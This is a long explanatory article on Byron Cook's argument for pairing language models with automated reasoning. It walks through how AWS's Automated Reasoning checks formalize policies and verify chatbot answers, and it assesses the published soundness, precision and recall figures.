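# Byron Cook's case for combining language models with formal logic

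## Why does Byron Cook say language models need a logical reasoner?

Byron Cook is a computer scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. He argues that organizations should pair language models, the statistical systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with programs that prove or refute statements in formal logic. A language model generates text from patterns in a very large body of writing, and it sometimes produces plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. A logic program applies explicit rules and can show which ones an answer follows from or breaks. Researchers call any combination of the two neurosymbolic AI. Cook thinks it would let people trust AI in finance, healthcare, tax, personnel policy and other fields where written rules determine the answer. AWS sells products built on this idea.

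Cook spent a decade at Microsoft Research and made his name with Terminator, a tool that proves automatically that a program will finish instead of running forever. Young (2026), in *The Fundamentals Behind the Future of AI*, credits that work with challenging long-held assumptions in computer science. Cook joined Amazon in 2015 and founded its Automated Reasoning Group. The group's first task was to translate AWS's security protocols into logic and look for holes in them, according to *How Amazon fights AI hallucinations with formal reasoning*, John Pavlus's Fast Company profile of Cook, reprinted by Kognitos. Software Engineering Daily's podcast interview *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails* (2026) also lists a professorship at University College London and a job as program manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Cook told ITWeb Brainstorm's *The science of being certain* (2025)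 that he struggled for most of his career to explain his work to people outside technology, but that it became easy once they had seen AI tools get things wrong.

### Proofs, counterexamples and "I don't know"

Automated reasoning, also called symbolic AI, is the use of algorithms to search for proofs or counterexamples in formal logic. A proof is a chain of steps from premises to a conclusion. Each step follows a fixed rule, and the proof guarantees the conclusion only if the premises are true. eWeek's *Amazon's Mitigating AI Hallucinations Through This Mathematical Method* gives an example from Amazon: if cats are mammals and mammals live on land, cats live on land. Software can check that step without any knowledge of cats, but it can't detect that the second premise is false. Combined with the fact that whales are mammals, the same premise proves that whales live on land.

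A counterexample is a case that fits the rules and makes a claim false. Suppose a company grants family leave to exactly those employees who have at least 12 months' service and work at least 25 hours a week. Its chatbot tells someone that two years' service is enough. An employee who has two years' service but works 10 hours a week is a counterexample to that claim, because the company's rule doesn't grant them leave.

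An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver finds such cases by itself. It decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all be true together. To test the chatbot's claim, a program gives the solver the company's rule and the denial of the claim, which is that some employee has at least 24 months' service and no right to leave. The solver finds values that fit, such as the 10-hour week, and those values are the counterexample. Had the chatbot said that two years' service and a 30-hour week are enough, no values would fit, because the rule would force the right to leave that the denial excludes. That result would prove the claim for every possible employee. Cook (2025), in *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*, an essay for Fortune, illustrates this with school algebra, where anyone who rewrites x + y as y + x has reasoned about infinitely many numbers in one step.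 AWS's *Prove it part 1* describes Zelkova, an engine AWS already uses to check customers' access policies by SMT solving.

The Lean theorem prover checks every step of a proof that a person or a language model has written in Lean's formal language. It can handle much richer mathematics than an SMT solver, but the person or model has to find the argument first. Cook told Software Engineering Daily that "automated" is almost a misnomer for such tools, since they automate only the checking.

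Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will finish. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Cook responded that toolmakers have to give something up, and that it should be the demand for an answer every time. A tool's usefulness then depends on how often it fails to answer, and on whose problems. Cook began with device drivers, the programs that connect an operating system to hardware, which by his account caused 85% of operating-system crashes in the early 2000s. They suited this approach because they were fairly small, with perhaps 60 loops and simple data structures. He later did the same for biologists who study gene regulation. Their questions usually had a typical size and shape, and he judged that a tool could answer about 95% of them and return "Sorry, I can't answer the question" for the rest.

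Cook applies the same thinking to AI. Most language models make the opposite trade-off: they nearly always produce an answer, but it is sometimes wrong. In the Fortune essay, Cook says a key feature of automated reasoning is that the outcome can be "I don't know". That outcome covers two situations a user would want to distinguish. Either the rules and known facts leave the question open, as when nobody has given the solver the employee's working hours, or the answer exists but the search runs out of time.

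### The argument in steps

Put in order, what Cook has argued in essays and interviews comes to this:

1. Language models hallucinate by their nature, and the capacity that makes them do it is also what makes them useful.
2. In some domains answers are right or wrong, and one can derive which from written rules.
3. In those domains an automated reasoner can prove an answer, refute it, or abstain.
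4. Language models now make such reasoners usable by people with no training in logic.
5. So organizations should combine the two wherever a wrong answer does real damage.

### Is hallucination inherent?

Cook calls hallucination fundamental to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. He also calls it their "greatest asset", because it is how they find links between distant concepts. About two weeks before his essay appeared in September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech published a less absolute account of hallucination.

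Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, separate two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a huge collection of text, and the result is a base model. They prove that a base model will generally make errors even if the collection contains none. The proof ties writing to judging. Take a base model and label a statement "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and "error" otherwise. Then test these labels on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training text and half random errors. If the labels are wrong for a share m of the mixture, the model's own error rate e when it generates text obeys

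e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it rates as likely and those statements' share of real text. Both corrections tend to be small, since each person has 364 wrong birthdays for every right one and ordinary pretraining pushes δ toward zero. Where no pattern separates true from false, as with the birthdays of obscure people, m is close to one half and e is close to one. The resulting rule of thumb is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

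The errors come from fitting any statistical model to language, so Cook's explanation is too narrow on this point. This proof doesn't depend on the model being a transformer or predicting one word at a time.

Kalai and colleagues, though, disagree with Cook that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem applies to base models, and they point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. They think the usual tests undermine the second stage of training, in which developers refine the base model. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" makes guessing the best policy, however low the model's confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence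 threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90%.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research, shows how much abstaining can reduce errors. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. It made about two thirds fewer errors than the older model and gave almost as many correct answers.

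Illinois Tech's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university library guide, cites the paper to support the view that hallucinations are inevitable, and Pavlus interprets OpenAI the same way in his profile of Cook. But OpenAI lists that view among the misconceptions it wants to correct. The paper's theorem applies to base models, not to the finished products that people use.

The "greatest asset" remark holds up somewhat better. Kalai and colleagues cite two earlier theoretical results according to which, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or lose part of the range of valid responses. Errors such as a false birthday do seem to accompany breadth, but only the breadth is an asset.

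Cook's argument depends less on all this than his wording suggests. He needs only that models state falsehoods often enough to matter, and that users cannot pick them out. The cautious model in OpenAI's comparison still meets that description, since 26 of every 48 answers it gave were wrong, and declining some questions does not prove its other answers correct. But the theorem applies most strongly to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, while Cook's domains consist of written rules that can be given to the model. Mistakes there probably look more like another of the paper's examples, in which models were asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, while DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, got it right. Errors of that kind become less common as models improve. The case for a logical reasoner therefore depends on how much harm the remaining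 errors do, and it would hold even if hallucination turned out to be avoidable in principle.

### Where answers are right or wrong

Cook's examples are everyday questions governed by rules, such as whether the US Family and Medical Leave Act entitles an employee to leave, whether New York's Department of Buildings allows an air conditioner in a particular spot, whether a two-family building needs sprinklers, and whether a payment would violate a company's tax strategy. He also mentioned travel and vacation policies to Software Engineering Daily. AWS suggests similar uses, including personnel policies, for Automated Reasoning checks, the service that tests a language model's answers against a customer's rules.

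Cook admits that real rules are messier than these questions imply. Building codes accumulate over the years and contradict one another. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, an interview on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, he says that one of the field's biggest challenges is getting groups of people to agree on rules and how to interpret them. Amazon faced this problem when its staff tried to establish exactly what AWS's access policies mean. Cook sees such conflicts as a reason to formalize rules, because formalizing them exposes the conflicts so that people can settle them. That is fair, but it changes the second step of the argument, because disputed rules yield a right answer only after someone with authority has chosen a reading.

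Cook claims much less for logical reasoning outside rule-bound domains. He would doubt any set of axioms for what makes a song or poem good, and any tool meant to prove that a home furnace will not break. People share no definition of a good poem that a solver could apply. Whether a furnace breaks is a matter of fact, but it depends on wear and faulty parts, which no set of rules can determine. Cook also treats whether a word is offensive as a statistical question. He does not draw a firm line between statistical and logical questions, since an argument in ordinary language may rest on chemistry, which is a formal system that a reasoner could work with.

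He also told Nihill, in *AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, that automated reasoning could not answer the old puzzle of who shaves the barber who shaves all the men in town who do not shave themselves. This is less of a limitation than it seems. If the barber is a man of the town and shaves only those men, a prover can show in a few steps that no such barber exists, so the question of who shaves him has no answer.

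### What language models add to the reasoner

Cook says automated reasoning tools typically need little computing power, because their steps take milliseconds and don't involve the matrix arithmetic that language models depend on. He is more guarded in conversation with Vogels, where he says the underlying problems are undecidable or, "if you're lucky", NP-complete. No known method solves every large case of such problems quickly, so scaling "will always be a challenge". Both statements can be true because the problems vary in size, from a question about one employee's leave, which involves a handful of variables, to a proof about a large program, which may involve millions.

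For decades, a shortage of experts limited the use of logical reasoners more than the tools did. Cook puts the number of specialists worldwide at about 3,000. He told Software Engineering Daily that solvers for pure true-or-false logic passed human ability long ago and can search a railway-signaling design with millions of variables, but only someone who understood logic could set up the problems. At Amazon, four or five of his friends guided the provers by hand. Language models can now do much of this work, partly because developers train them on the output of these tools. Cook speaks of a thousandfold gain in productivity for the experts, but he gives no measurement to support that figure.

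The larger change is for everyone else. A language model can translate an ordinary sentence into logic, which researchers call autoformalization, and can turn a formula back into plain words for someone who cannot read it. An HR manager could then query a solver without knowing that it exists. But the solver would be reasoning from formulas written by a language model, and language models are known to make mistakes. Cook puts "getting autoformalization right" first among the field's open challenges.

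### What Cook means by trust

In the conversation with Vogels, Cook says that a lack of trust often keeps generative AI out of real use with customers. He had heard this from clients. According to the Kognitos reprint, regulated financial firms such as Goldman Sachs and the hedge fund Bridgewater had come to rely on AWS's proofs about its own security. When they took up language models, they wanted to keep the "one small thing" they had grown used to, which was trust.

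How much logical reasoning a system needs depends on the stakes. Someone who uses AI to help write poetry needs none, Cook told All Things Distributed, but it is crucial in banking, where software might move a customer's money. The stakes are also high in city zoning, where a builder who acts on a chatbot's wrong advice may put up something illegal. Cook hopes a city could replace the line at the department of buildings with a system that answers in seconds, and he expects people who cannot afford experts to gain the most.

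Cook's notion of trust is narrower than the everyday one. Someone must define good and bad behavior in a specification, a formal statement of what a program must or must not do, and a reasoner then proves or disproves that the system meets it. A chatbot that books travel, for example, could give the user "an artifact that can be checked independently", Cook told Nihill, with the reasons why the booking was correct. The proof shows only that the system follows the written rules, so it can succeed even if a leave policy is unfair or an employee misreports her hours.

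### Three ways to combine the methods

In an interview with Software Engineering Daily, Cook described a range of ways to combine a reasoner with a language model. At one end, developers use the reasoner to make training data. Lean can supply large numbers of true and false theorems, and training on them makes a model more capable. The Chinese company DeepSeek has combined Lean with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. This kind of training may improve everything the model does, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

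The reasoner can also check the output of a finished model. Either the model writes its answer in a formal language or a separate step translates it, and the reasoner tests the result. Automated Reasoning checks works this way. Cook also points to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, which he says generates no false arguments because it uses Lean.

Reasoning inside inference, the process in which a model produces its output piece by piece, falls between these two. The TWIML AI Podcast's *Automated Reasoning to Prevent LLM Hallucination with Byron Cook* mentions two techniques that would suit it. One restricts what the model may write next, so that it cannot continue in a way that breaks a rule. The other, backtracking, abandons a partial answer once it has gone wrong and resumes from an earlier point. Cook sees a good deal of work at the two ends of the range and less in the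 middle.

Cook told Vogels that neurosymbolic AI is "the only way" to deliver the trust that people need. This is a stronger claim than the five steps require. They would still work if combining language models with logic were just the best available option, whereas "only" also rules out human review and better language models on their own. Cook also made the claim about neurosymbolic AI in general, but the reason he gave, the mathematical rigor of proof, applies to an answer only when a reasoner has checked it.

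## How does a reasoner check a chatbot's answer?

Automated Reasoning checks work in two stages. Before the chatbot goes into use, the service turns an organization's written policy into logic, and people who know the policy correct the result. Each time the chatbot answers a question, the service also turns the question and answer into logic, and an SMT solver tests them against the policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, including Cook, describes both stages. It revises a paper that Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published under the same title.

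Their running example is a park's price list. The rules are short, but they interact:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors, meaning people over 65, get a 40% discount. Anyone who gets a discount also pays a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors may pay up to half of the final admission fee in credits, each worth $1. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in batches of five. Anyone who uses them gets a discount of 25% at most.
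- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior who has $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit in the low season. The chatbot says no.

### From a document to a policy model

The service first splits the policy into spans of text, because language models make more mistakes when they have to handle a long document at once. A language model goes through each span, picks out the statements that logic can express, and writes variables and rules for them. Each variable has a type, such as true-or-false or decimal number, and a description in plain English. One of the park's rules comes out as

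`(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`

The rule is written in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers that puts each operator before the things it applies to. It means that if it is low season, the admission fee equals 0.75 times the base fee. When the language model writes something malformed, the service sends back the faulty lines with the reasons they failed, and the model tries again.

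Separate spans often give one thing two names or use the same name for two things. To fix this, the service represents the text of each variable as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and groups variables whose embeddings are similar. It turns each group into a single variable, renames any that share a name but belong to different groups, and drops duplicate rules. The result is the policy model, which had 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules for one 274-page document.

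Similar embeddings are only a rough sign of similar meaning, so some duplicates remain. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* warns customers to look for pairs such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`. The guide also gives examples of text that cannot be turned into useful rules. A promise to handle refunds "on a case-by-case basis" contains neither a condition nor an outcome.

### How people vet the model

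Vetting starts with a linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code. It lists variables that no rule uses, rules that contradict each other, and groups of rules that share no variables. Such groups may be harmless, since a company's leave policy has little to do with its expenses policy, but they may also mean that one concept still has two names.

People can then inspect the rules, either in SMT-LIB or in structured English. The service writes the English version with fixed templates such as "if … then …" instead of a language model, which might describe a rule wrongly. It also produces a fidelity report, which links every rule to the statements in the source document that support it. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, this lets experts on the policy examine the rules without understanding formal logic.

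Rules need careful inspection because a wrong rule can look right. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* contains an example. A source document requires "12+ months" of service for parental leave, but the guide's corrected rule grants leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months. A full-time employee with exactly 12 months meets the written requirement, but the rule doesn't cover them.

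Tests catch other errors. The solver can generate scenarios, which are sets of values that the rules permit, and a reviewer decides whether each could really occur. In an example from AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, the scenario is a full-time employee who has three months' service and a right to parental leave, although the policy requires 12 months. This can happen because a rule that grants leave to people with enough service doesn't deny it to everyone else. A reader usually takes "if" to mean "only if" in such a policy, but a solver doesn't, so somebody has to add a rule that denies leave to the rest. Cook described a similar technique to Software Engineering Daily, in which a program uses a formula's structure to find interesting corner cases and puts them into ordinary language for people who don't know logic.

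Generated scenarios involve no translation from English, so a bad one must come from a bad rule. Customers can also test the service with a question, an answer and the verdict they expect. These tests include the translation, so a failure could come from either the translation or the rules. AWS suggests checking the translation first, because it is the more common cause and clarifying a variable's description is less risky than adding a rule.

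Much of the repair work used to be manual. In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* announced one process that works out which changes would make a policy pass its tests, and another that rewrites the variable descriptions behind ambiguous translations. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* demonstrates the first on a chatbot that grants parental leave to a part-time employee with eight months' service. The translation is correct, but the only relevant rule gives leave to everyone after six months, so the answer passes. The customer asks for a rule that excludes part-time employees. The old rule must also be narrowed, because it would still grant the leave and conflict with the new one. A person must approve every change, and the screen shows each test's result before and after it.

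### Translating the answer

Once the policy model is ready, the service can check answers. Language models translate each question and answer into one or more pairs, each with premises P and a conclusion C. The premises are the facts from the conversation, and the conclusion is the claim to check. In the park example, P is that the visitor is a senior, that it is low season and that the visitor has $35.40 in total. C is that the park does not let the visitor in.

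The translation has to use the policy model's variables, and AWS calls the descriptions of those variables the most important factor in translating accurately. If the description of `tenureMonths` is only "How long the employee has worked", a language model may not convert two years into 24 months.

The solver cannot notice a mistake of this kind, because it never sees the English. The service therefore has several language models translate the same text, three in the standard setup, and the solver compares their meanings. Cook told Software Engineering Daily that confidence in a translation grows with the number of attempts that a prover finds equivalent. The service expresses that confidence as a score. For k translations, the score of a pair is

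confidence(P, C) = (number of translations T for which T ⊨ (P ⇒ C) and T ⊭ ¬P) / k

Here ⇒ means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The symbol ⊨ means "entails", meaning that no assignment of values makes the left side true and the right side false, and ⊭ means "does not entail". So a translation supports a pair if "if P, then C" follows from it and it does not rule out P. The second condition is needed because logic counts "if P, then C" as true whenever P is false, so a translation that ruled out P would otherwise support every conclusion.

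One translation can support another without being supported by it. Suppose one model translates an answer as "anyone with at least $50 can enter" and another as "anyone with at least $40 can enter". The second entails the first, but not vice versa. With just these two translations, the $50 version would score 2/2 and the $40 version 1/2.

In the park example, all three translations matched, so the score was 3/3. If one model had written that the visitor can enter, the service would have returned two pairs, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. The default threshold is 3/3, so the service would not have given a verdict on the truth of either. Customers can lower the threshold to get more verdicts, but this raises the risk of accepting a wrong translation.

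The score measures agreement among the models, which doesn't guarantee that their translation is correct. If a vague description leads all three models to translate "two years" as 2 months, the score is still 3/3, and the solver will apply the rules correctly to the wrong facts about the employee.

### The seven verdicts

The solver then checks whether M (the policy model), P and C can all be true together, and whether M, P and ¬C can. The claim is Valid if only the first combination is possible, and Invalid if only the second is. If both are possible, the rules and the stated facts don't settle the claim, and the verdict is Satisfiable. If neither is possible, the premises contradict the rules, and the verdict is Impossible. The other three verdicts cover text that never reaches this test.

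| Verdict | Condition | What comes back with it |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long | No logical explanation |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | Two competing translations and a case where they differ |
| NoTranslations | The policy's variables cannot express the text | The passages without a translation |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The rules that conflict with the premises or each other |
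| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The rules that the claim breaks |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The rules that prove the claim |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P ⊭ C and M ∧ P ⊭ ¬C | One scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false |

The symbol ∧ means "and". The checker tries the verdicts in the order listed and stops at the first that fits. Impossible has to come before Invalid and Valid because, from premises that can never all be true, the solver could prove both the claim and its opposite.

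The verdicts Satisfiable and TooComplex both amount to Cook's "I don't know". An application can respond to Satisfiable by asking the user another question, but for TooComplex, AWS suggests shorter inputs or a simpler policy.

When an answer contains several claims, AWS reports the worst result as the overall verdict, so one Invalid claim outweighs any number of Valid ones. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service returns its findings without blocking the answer. The customer's software then shows the answer, has a language model rewrite it, or asks the user for more information.

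### Is $35.40 enough?

The visitor can pay in cash alone or buy credits first. Buying credits cuts the senior discount from 40% to 25%, but each dollar of credit costs only 60 cents.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9 |
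| Rest of the fee, in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits, the visitor is 35 cents short. With 15 credits, the visitor gets in with about six cents to spare. No other purchase works, because ten credits bring the total to about $37.54 and 20 would cover more than half of the fee. The chatbot's "no" does not follow from the policy, so the verdict is Satisfiable. The solver returns one scenario in which the visitor buys credits and gets in, and one in which the visitor buys none and does not get in.

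Most people would call the chatbot's answer simply wrong, because the visitor asked whether they can get in and there is a way to do it. The service's verdict is milder because its logic has no quantifiers, the parts of logic that express "for every" and "there is some". The translation therefore can't express whether some purchase of credits would be enough. It leaves the purchase unspecified, so the claim is true for some purchases and false for others. An and colleagues chose this simpler logic because policies written for people seldom need complicated quantifiers. The difference matters little here, since the answer isn't judged Valid either way.

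The result also depends on what "final expense" means. The policy model applies the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the park meant to tax the whole $38.125 fee, including the part paid in credits, the total would be about $35.94. No purchase would then bring the price down to $35.40 or less, and the chatbot's "no" would be Valid.

An and colleagues also gave the policy, the question and the answer to two 2025 Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked whether the answer was valid. Both models said it was. They calculated the price of $35.75 correctly, but dismissed the credits because of the smaller discount, without calculating what the visit would cost with credits. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is no guide to current ones. It does show how a plausible shortcut can hide a wrong answer from a reader who doesn't redo the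 sums.

### What an auditor can check

The solver's output is more definite than a language model's account of its own reasoning. An auditor can compare the translation with the original words to see whether the premises and conclusion are right. If a claim is Valid, the returned rules are sufficient to prove it, so the auditor can run the proof again in a different theorem prover. If a claim is Satisfiable, the two scenarios point to the missing fact, as the credits do in the park example.

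The same record can expose a fault in the policy model when the chatbot is right. An and colleagues found such a case in the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. Near the beginning, the policy says that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel. Further on, it lists exceptions. A passenger asks about a flight that operated without them because the airline denied them boarding, and the chatbot says they can have a refund. The verdict is Impossible, and the checker returns two rules:

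1. If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
2. If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund.

For this passenger, the first rule forbids the refund and the second grants it. Together, the rules imply that no such passenger can exist, so the verdict concerns the premises and not the chatbot's claim. A human reader can easily follow a general rule that has exceptions later in the document, but the language model had turned both passages into rules without exceptions, and the solver treated them as equally binding. Some formal languages, such as Catala, which is designed for translating legislation into code, have a built-in way to let an exception override a general rule. In the AWS system, someone has to write the exception into the first rule. The solver shows that the two rules clash, but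 not which one the airline would want to change.

The service can also judge an answer Valid without checking all of it. In an AWS example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy model has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may judge the claim Valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the passages it could not translate, so an auditor needs to read that list as well as the verdict.

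The record also doesn't explain why the chatbot gave its answer. The checker works only with the finished text, so it would return the same verdict whether the model had applied the policy correctly or made a lucky guess. The solver constructs the proof afterwards as a justification, and the chatbot may never have followed any of the proof's steps.

The proof also cannot establish that the rules match what the policy's writers meant. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is at least five hours late, but it isn't clear whether this includes people who waited and took the delayed flight. A policy model could be built on either reading and yield a correct proof, and only the airline can say which reading it intended.

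## How reliable is the check?

Cook told All Things Distributed that Automated Reasoning checks can "verify accuracy by up to 99%". AWS has advertised that number since it released the service to all customers in August 2025. The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), neither defines "verification accuracy" nor gives any test data. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gives the figure as up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". AWS was still using the number the following summer, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In AWS's own published evaluation, the service recognized about 15 of every 100 correct answers, though most readers would take the advertised figure to mean that it recognizes 99.

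The 99% in that evaluation is a different quantity. An and colleagues call it soundness and define it as

soundness score = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

A wrong approval occurs when the service returns Valid for an answer that is not valid. In logic, a sound system never proves a false conclusion from true premises, and solvers are built to be sound. The soundness score, however, covers the whole service, including the translations, which can be wrong even when they match. "That's why we're 99%, not 100%," Cook said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*.

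### Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions

An and colleagues tested the service using ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about long documents in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. They used 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not approve. They made most of the 186 by altering correct answers, either removing a condition, swapping yes and no, or merging two answers that contradict each other. They acknowledge that real chatbots may make other kinds of mistakes. The service built the policy models automatically, and nobody vetted them. They ran each of the 563 question-answer pairs through the checker three times, because a language model may translate the same text differently on each run.

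At the strictest setting, where all three translations must agree, the service approved 169 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones. Its soundness score was 99.4% and its precision was 94.4%. The service did not approve the other 962 correct answers, so its recall was 14.9%. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

A checker can get a high soundness score by approving very little. One that approves nothing scores 100%, while one that approves everything scores 67%, because about a third of the answers in the test were incorrect. A checker that approved 179 answers at random would make about 59 wrong approvals and score 96.5%. The service made ten wrong approvals, so it can clearly tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but its score of 99.4% is less impressive when compared with the random checker's 96.5%.

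Someone who has just received an approved answer will care more about precision, the share of approvals that are correct. About 5.6% of the service's approvals were wrong. An and colleagues considered making precision their main measure but decided against it after talking to customers, who run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. That measure makes sense for operators, but people who use the chatbot could easily mistake it for the chance that an approval they have received is wrong.

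Both measures also depend on how often the chatbot is right. If it were right 95% of the time, and the checker approved correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as in the test, fewer than 1% of approvals would be wrong.

### A language model as judge

A simpler way to check an answer is to give another language model the policy document and ask for a verdict. An and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model, with and without extended thinking, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers. They also tried a panel of three judges and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies among several sampled answers.

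| Checker | Soundness score | Precision | Recall | Right approvals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 169 | 10 |
| AWS service, two of three agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 191 | 14 |
| AWS service, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 317 | 27 |
| Three judges, all agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 366 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 400 | 35 |
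| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 622 | 49 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 976 | 118 |

With extended thinking, 7.3% of Claude's approvals were wrong, compared with 5.6% of the service's. That gap could easily be due to chance, since the service's ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four different answers, each checked up to three times. Claude also approved almost four times as many correct answers as the service did. The service's lead is much clearer on the incorrect answers, of which it approved 1.8% and Claude approved 8.8%.

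Much of that lead seems to come from requiring agreement. With a single translation, the service did about as well as the panel of three judges. The closest rival to the strictest setting would be a unanimous panel of judges that all use extended thinking, but An and colleagues don't report testing one.

These results count against Cook's claim that neurosymbolic AI is "the only way" to deliver trust. If trust means that few approvals are wrong, an ordinary language model came close. The claim is stronger if trust requires a record that an auditor can check, because a judge's explanation is only more text from a language model. An and colleagues expect their translations to improve as models do, but a judge would improve too, so the comparison may be different with current models.

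A language model can also work directly from the rules. In ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*, Peter van der Putten, who heads the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems and teaches at Leiden University, wondered why a company would not give its rules to the chatbot in the first place. An and colleagues tried something similar with the panel of judges. When they replaced the source document with the rules from the policy model, the panel's soundness score rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, while recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%.

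In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) put rules of this kind into the instructions of an AI agent that answers questions about company finances. The agent reached 94.7% factual correctness, and the rules accounted for 4.3 percentage points of that. No solver checked its answers, so translated rules can be useful even without a proof. But a model can ignore or misapply its instructions, and van der Putten himself suggested that some companies would want a separate layer of control or audit.

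### What happens to the other answers

An and colleagues defend the low recall as a deliberate choice. A chatbot that wrongly tells customers they qualify for 0% interest harms many people. An unapproved answer can go back to the language model for revision or on to a member of staff.

Compared with Claude in its thinking mode, the service made 39 fewer wrong approvals but held back 453 more correct answers. That trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong approval does more than about 12 times as much harm as a needless delay, which is plausible for a loan but less so for a question about vacation days. The trade-off gets worse as the chatbot improves, because the checker has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to hold back. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and both checkers kept their current error rates, a wrong approval would have to do about 110 times as much harm as a needless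 delay.

Some unapproved answers pass after revision. An and colleagues collected customer-facing policies from six businesses, had people vet the policy models, and had a language model rewrite unapproved answers using the checker's feedback. The share of answers that the service approved rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Most of the gain came from answers with the verdict Satisfiable, where the two scenarios show which condition is missing. Within five rounds, 69% of those answers became Valid, as did 83% of the Invalid ones. The success rate was only 25% for ambiguous translations, and no answer with the verdict Impossible became Valid. In such cases, the policy model often needs repair.

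The 46% is based on the service's own judgments, so it doesn't show how many revised answers were right. On ConditionalQA, with unvetted policy models, approvals rose much less, from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten.

Human annotators had marked 14 of the ConditionalQA questions as impossible to answer from the document, which provides a check from outside the system. An and colleagues ran up to ten rounds of revision using each checker's own feedback. After the final round, the service approved an answer to one of the 14 questions, the panel of judges approved answers to nine, and three more lenient methods approved answers to all 14. Each rewrite gives a checker another chance to make a mistake, so strictness matters more when a model keeps revising until it passes. These results are probably the evaluation's best evidence for using the service instead of a judge.

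Vetting the policy model also makes the check more reliable. For Ryanair's refund policy, An and colleagues assembled 62 tests from the policy's wording, a language model and three people. With the unvetted policy model, the service approved 11 of the 44 correct answers and 2 of the 18 incorrect ones. Its soundness score was 96.8%, below AWS's target of 99%. After several hours of vetting, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones, so recall rose from 25% to 45.5% and the soundness score reached 100%.

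Eighteen incorrect answers are too few to support much confidence in that 100%. A checker that let through one incorrect answer in ten would still stop all 18 about 15% of the time. The team had also run some of the tests during the vetting and held back only about a third.

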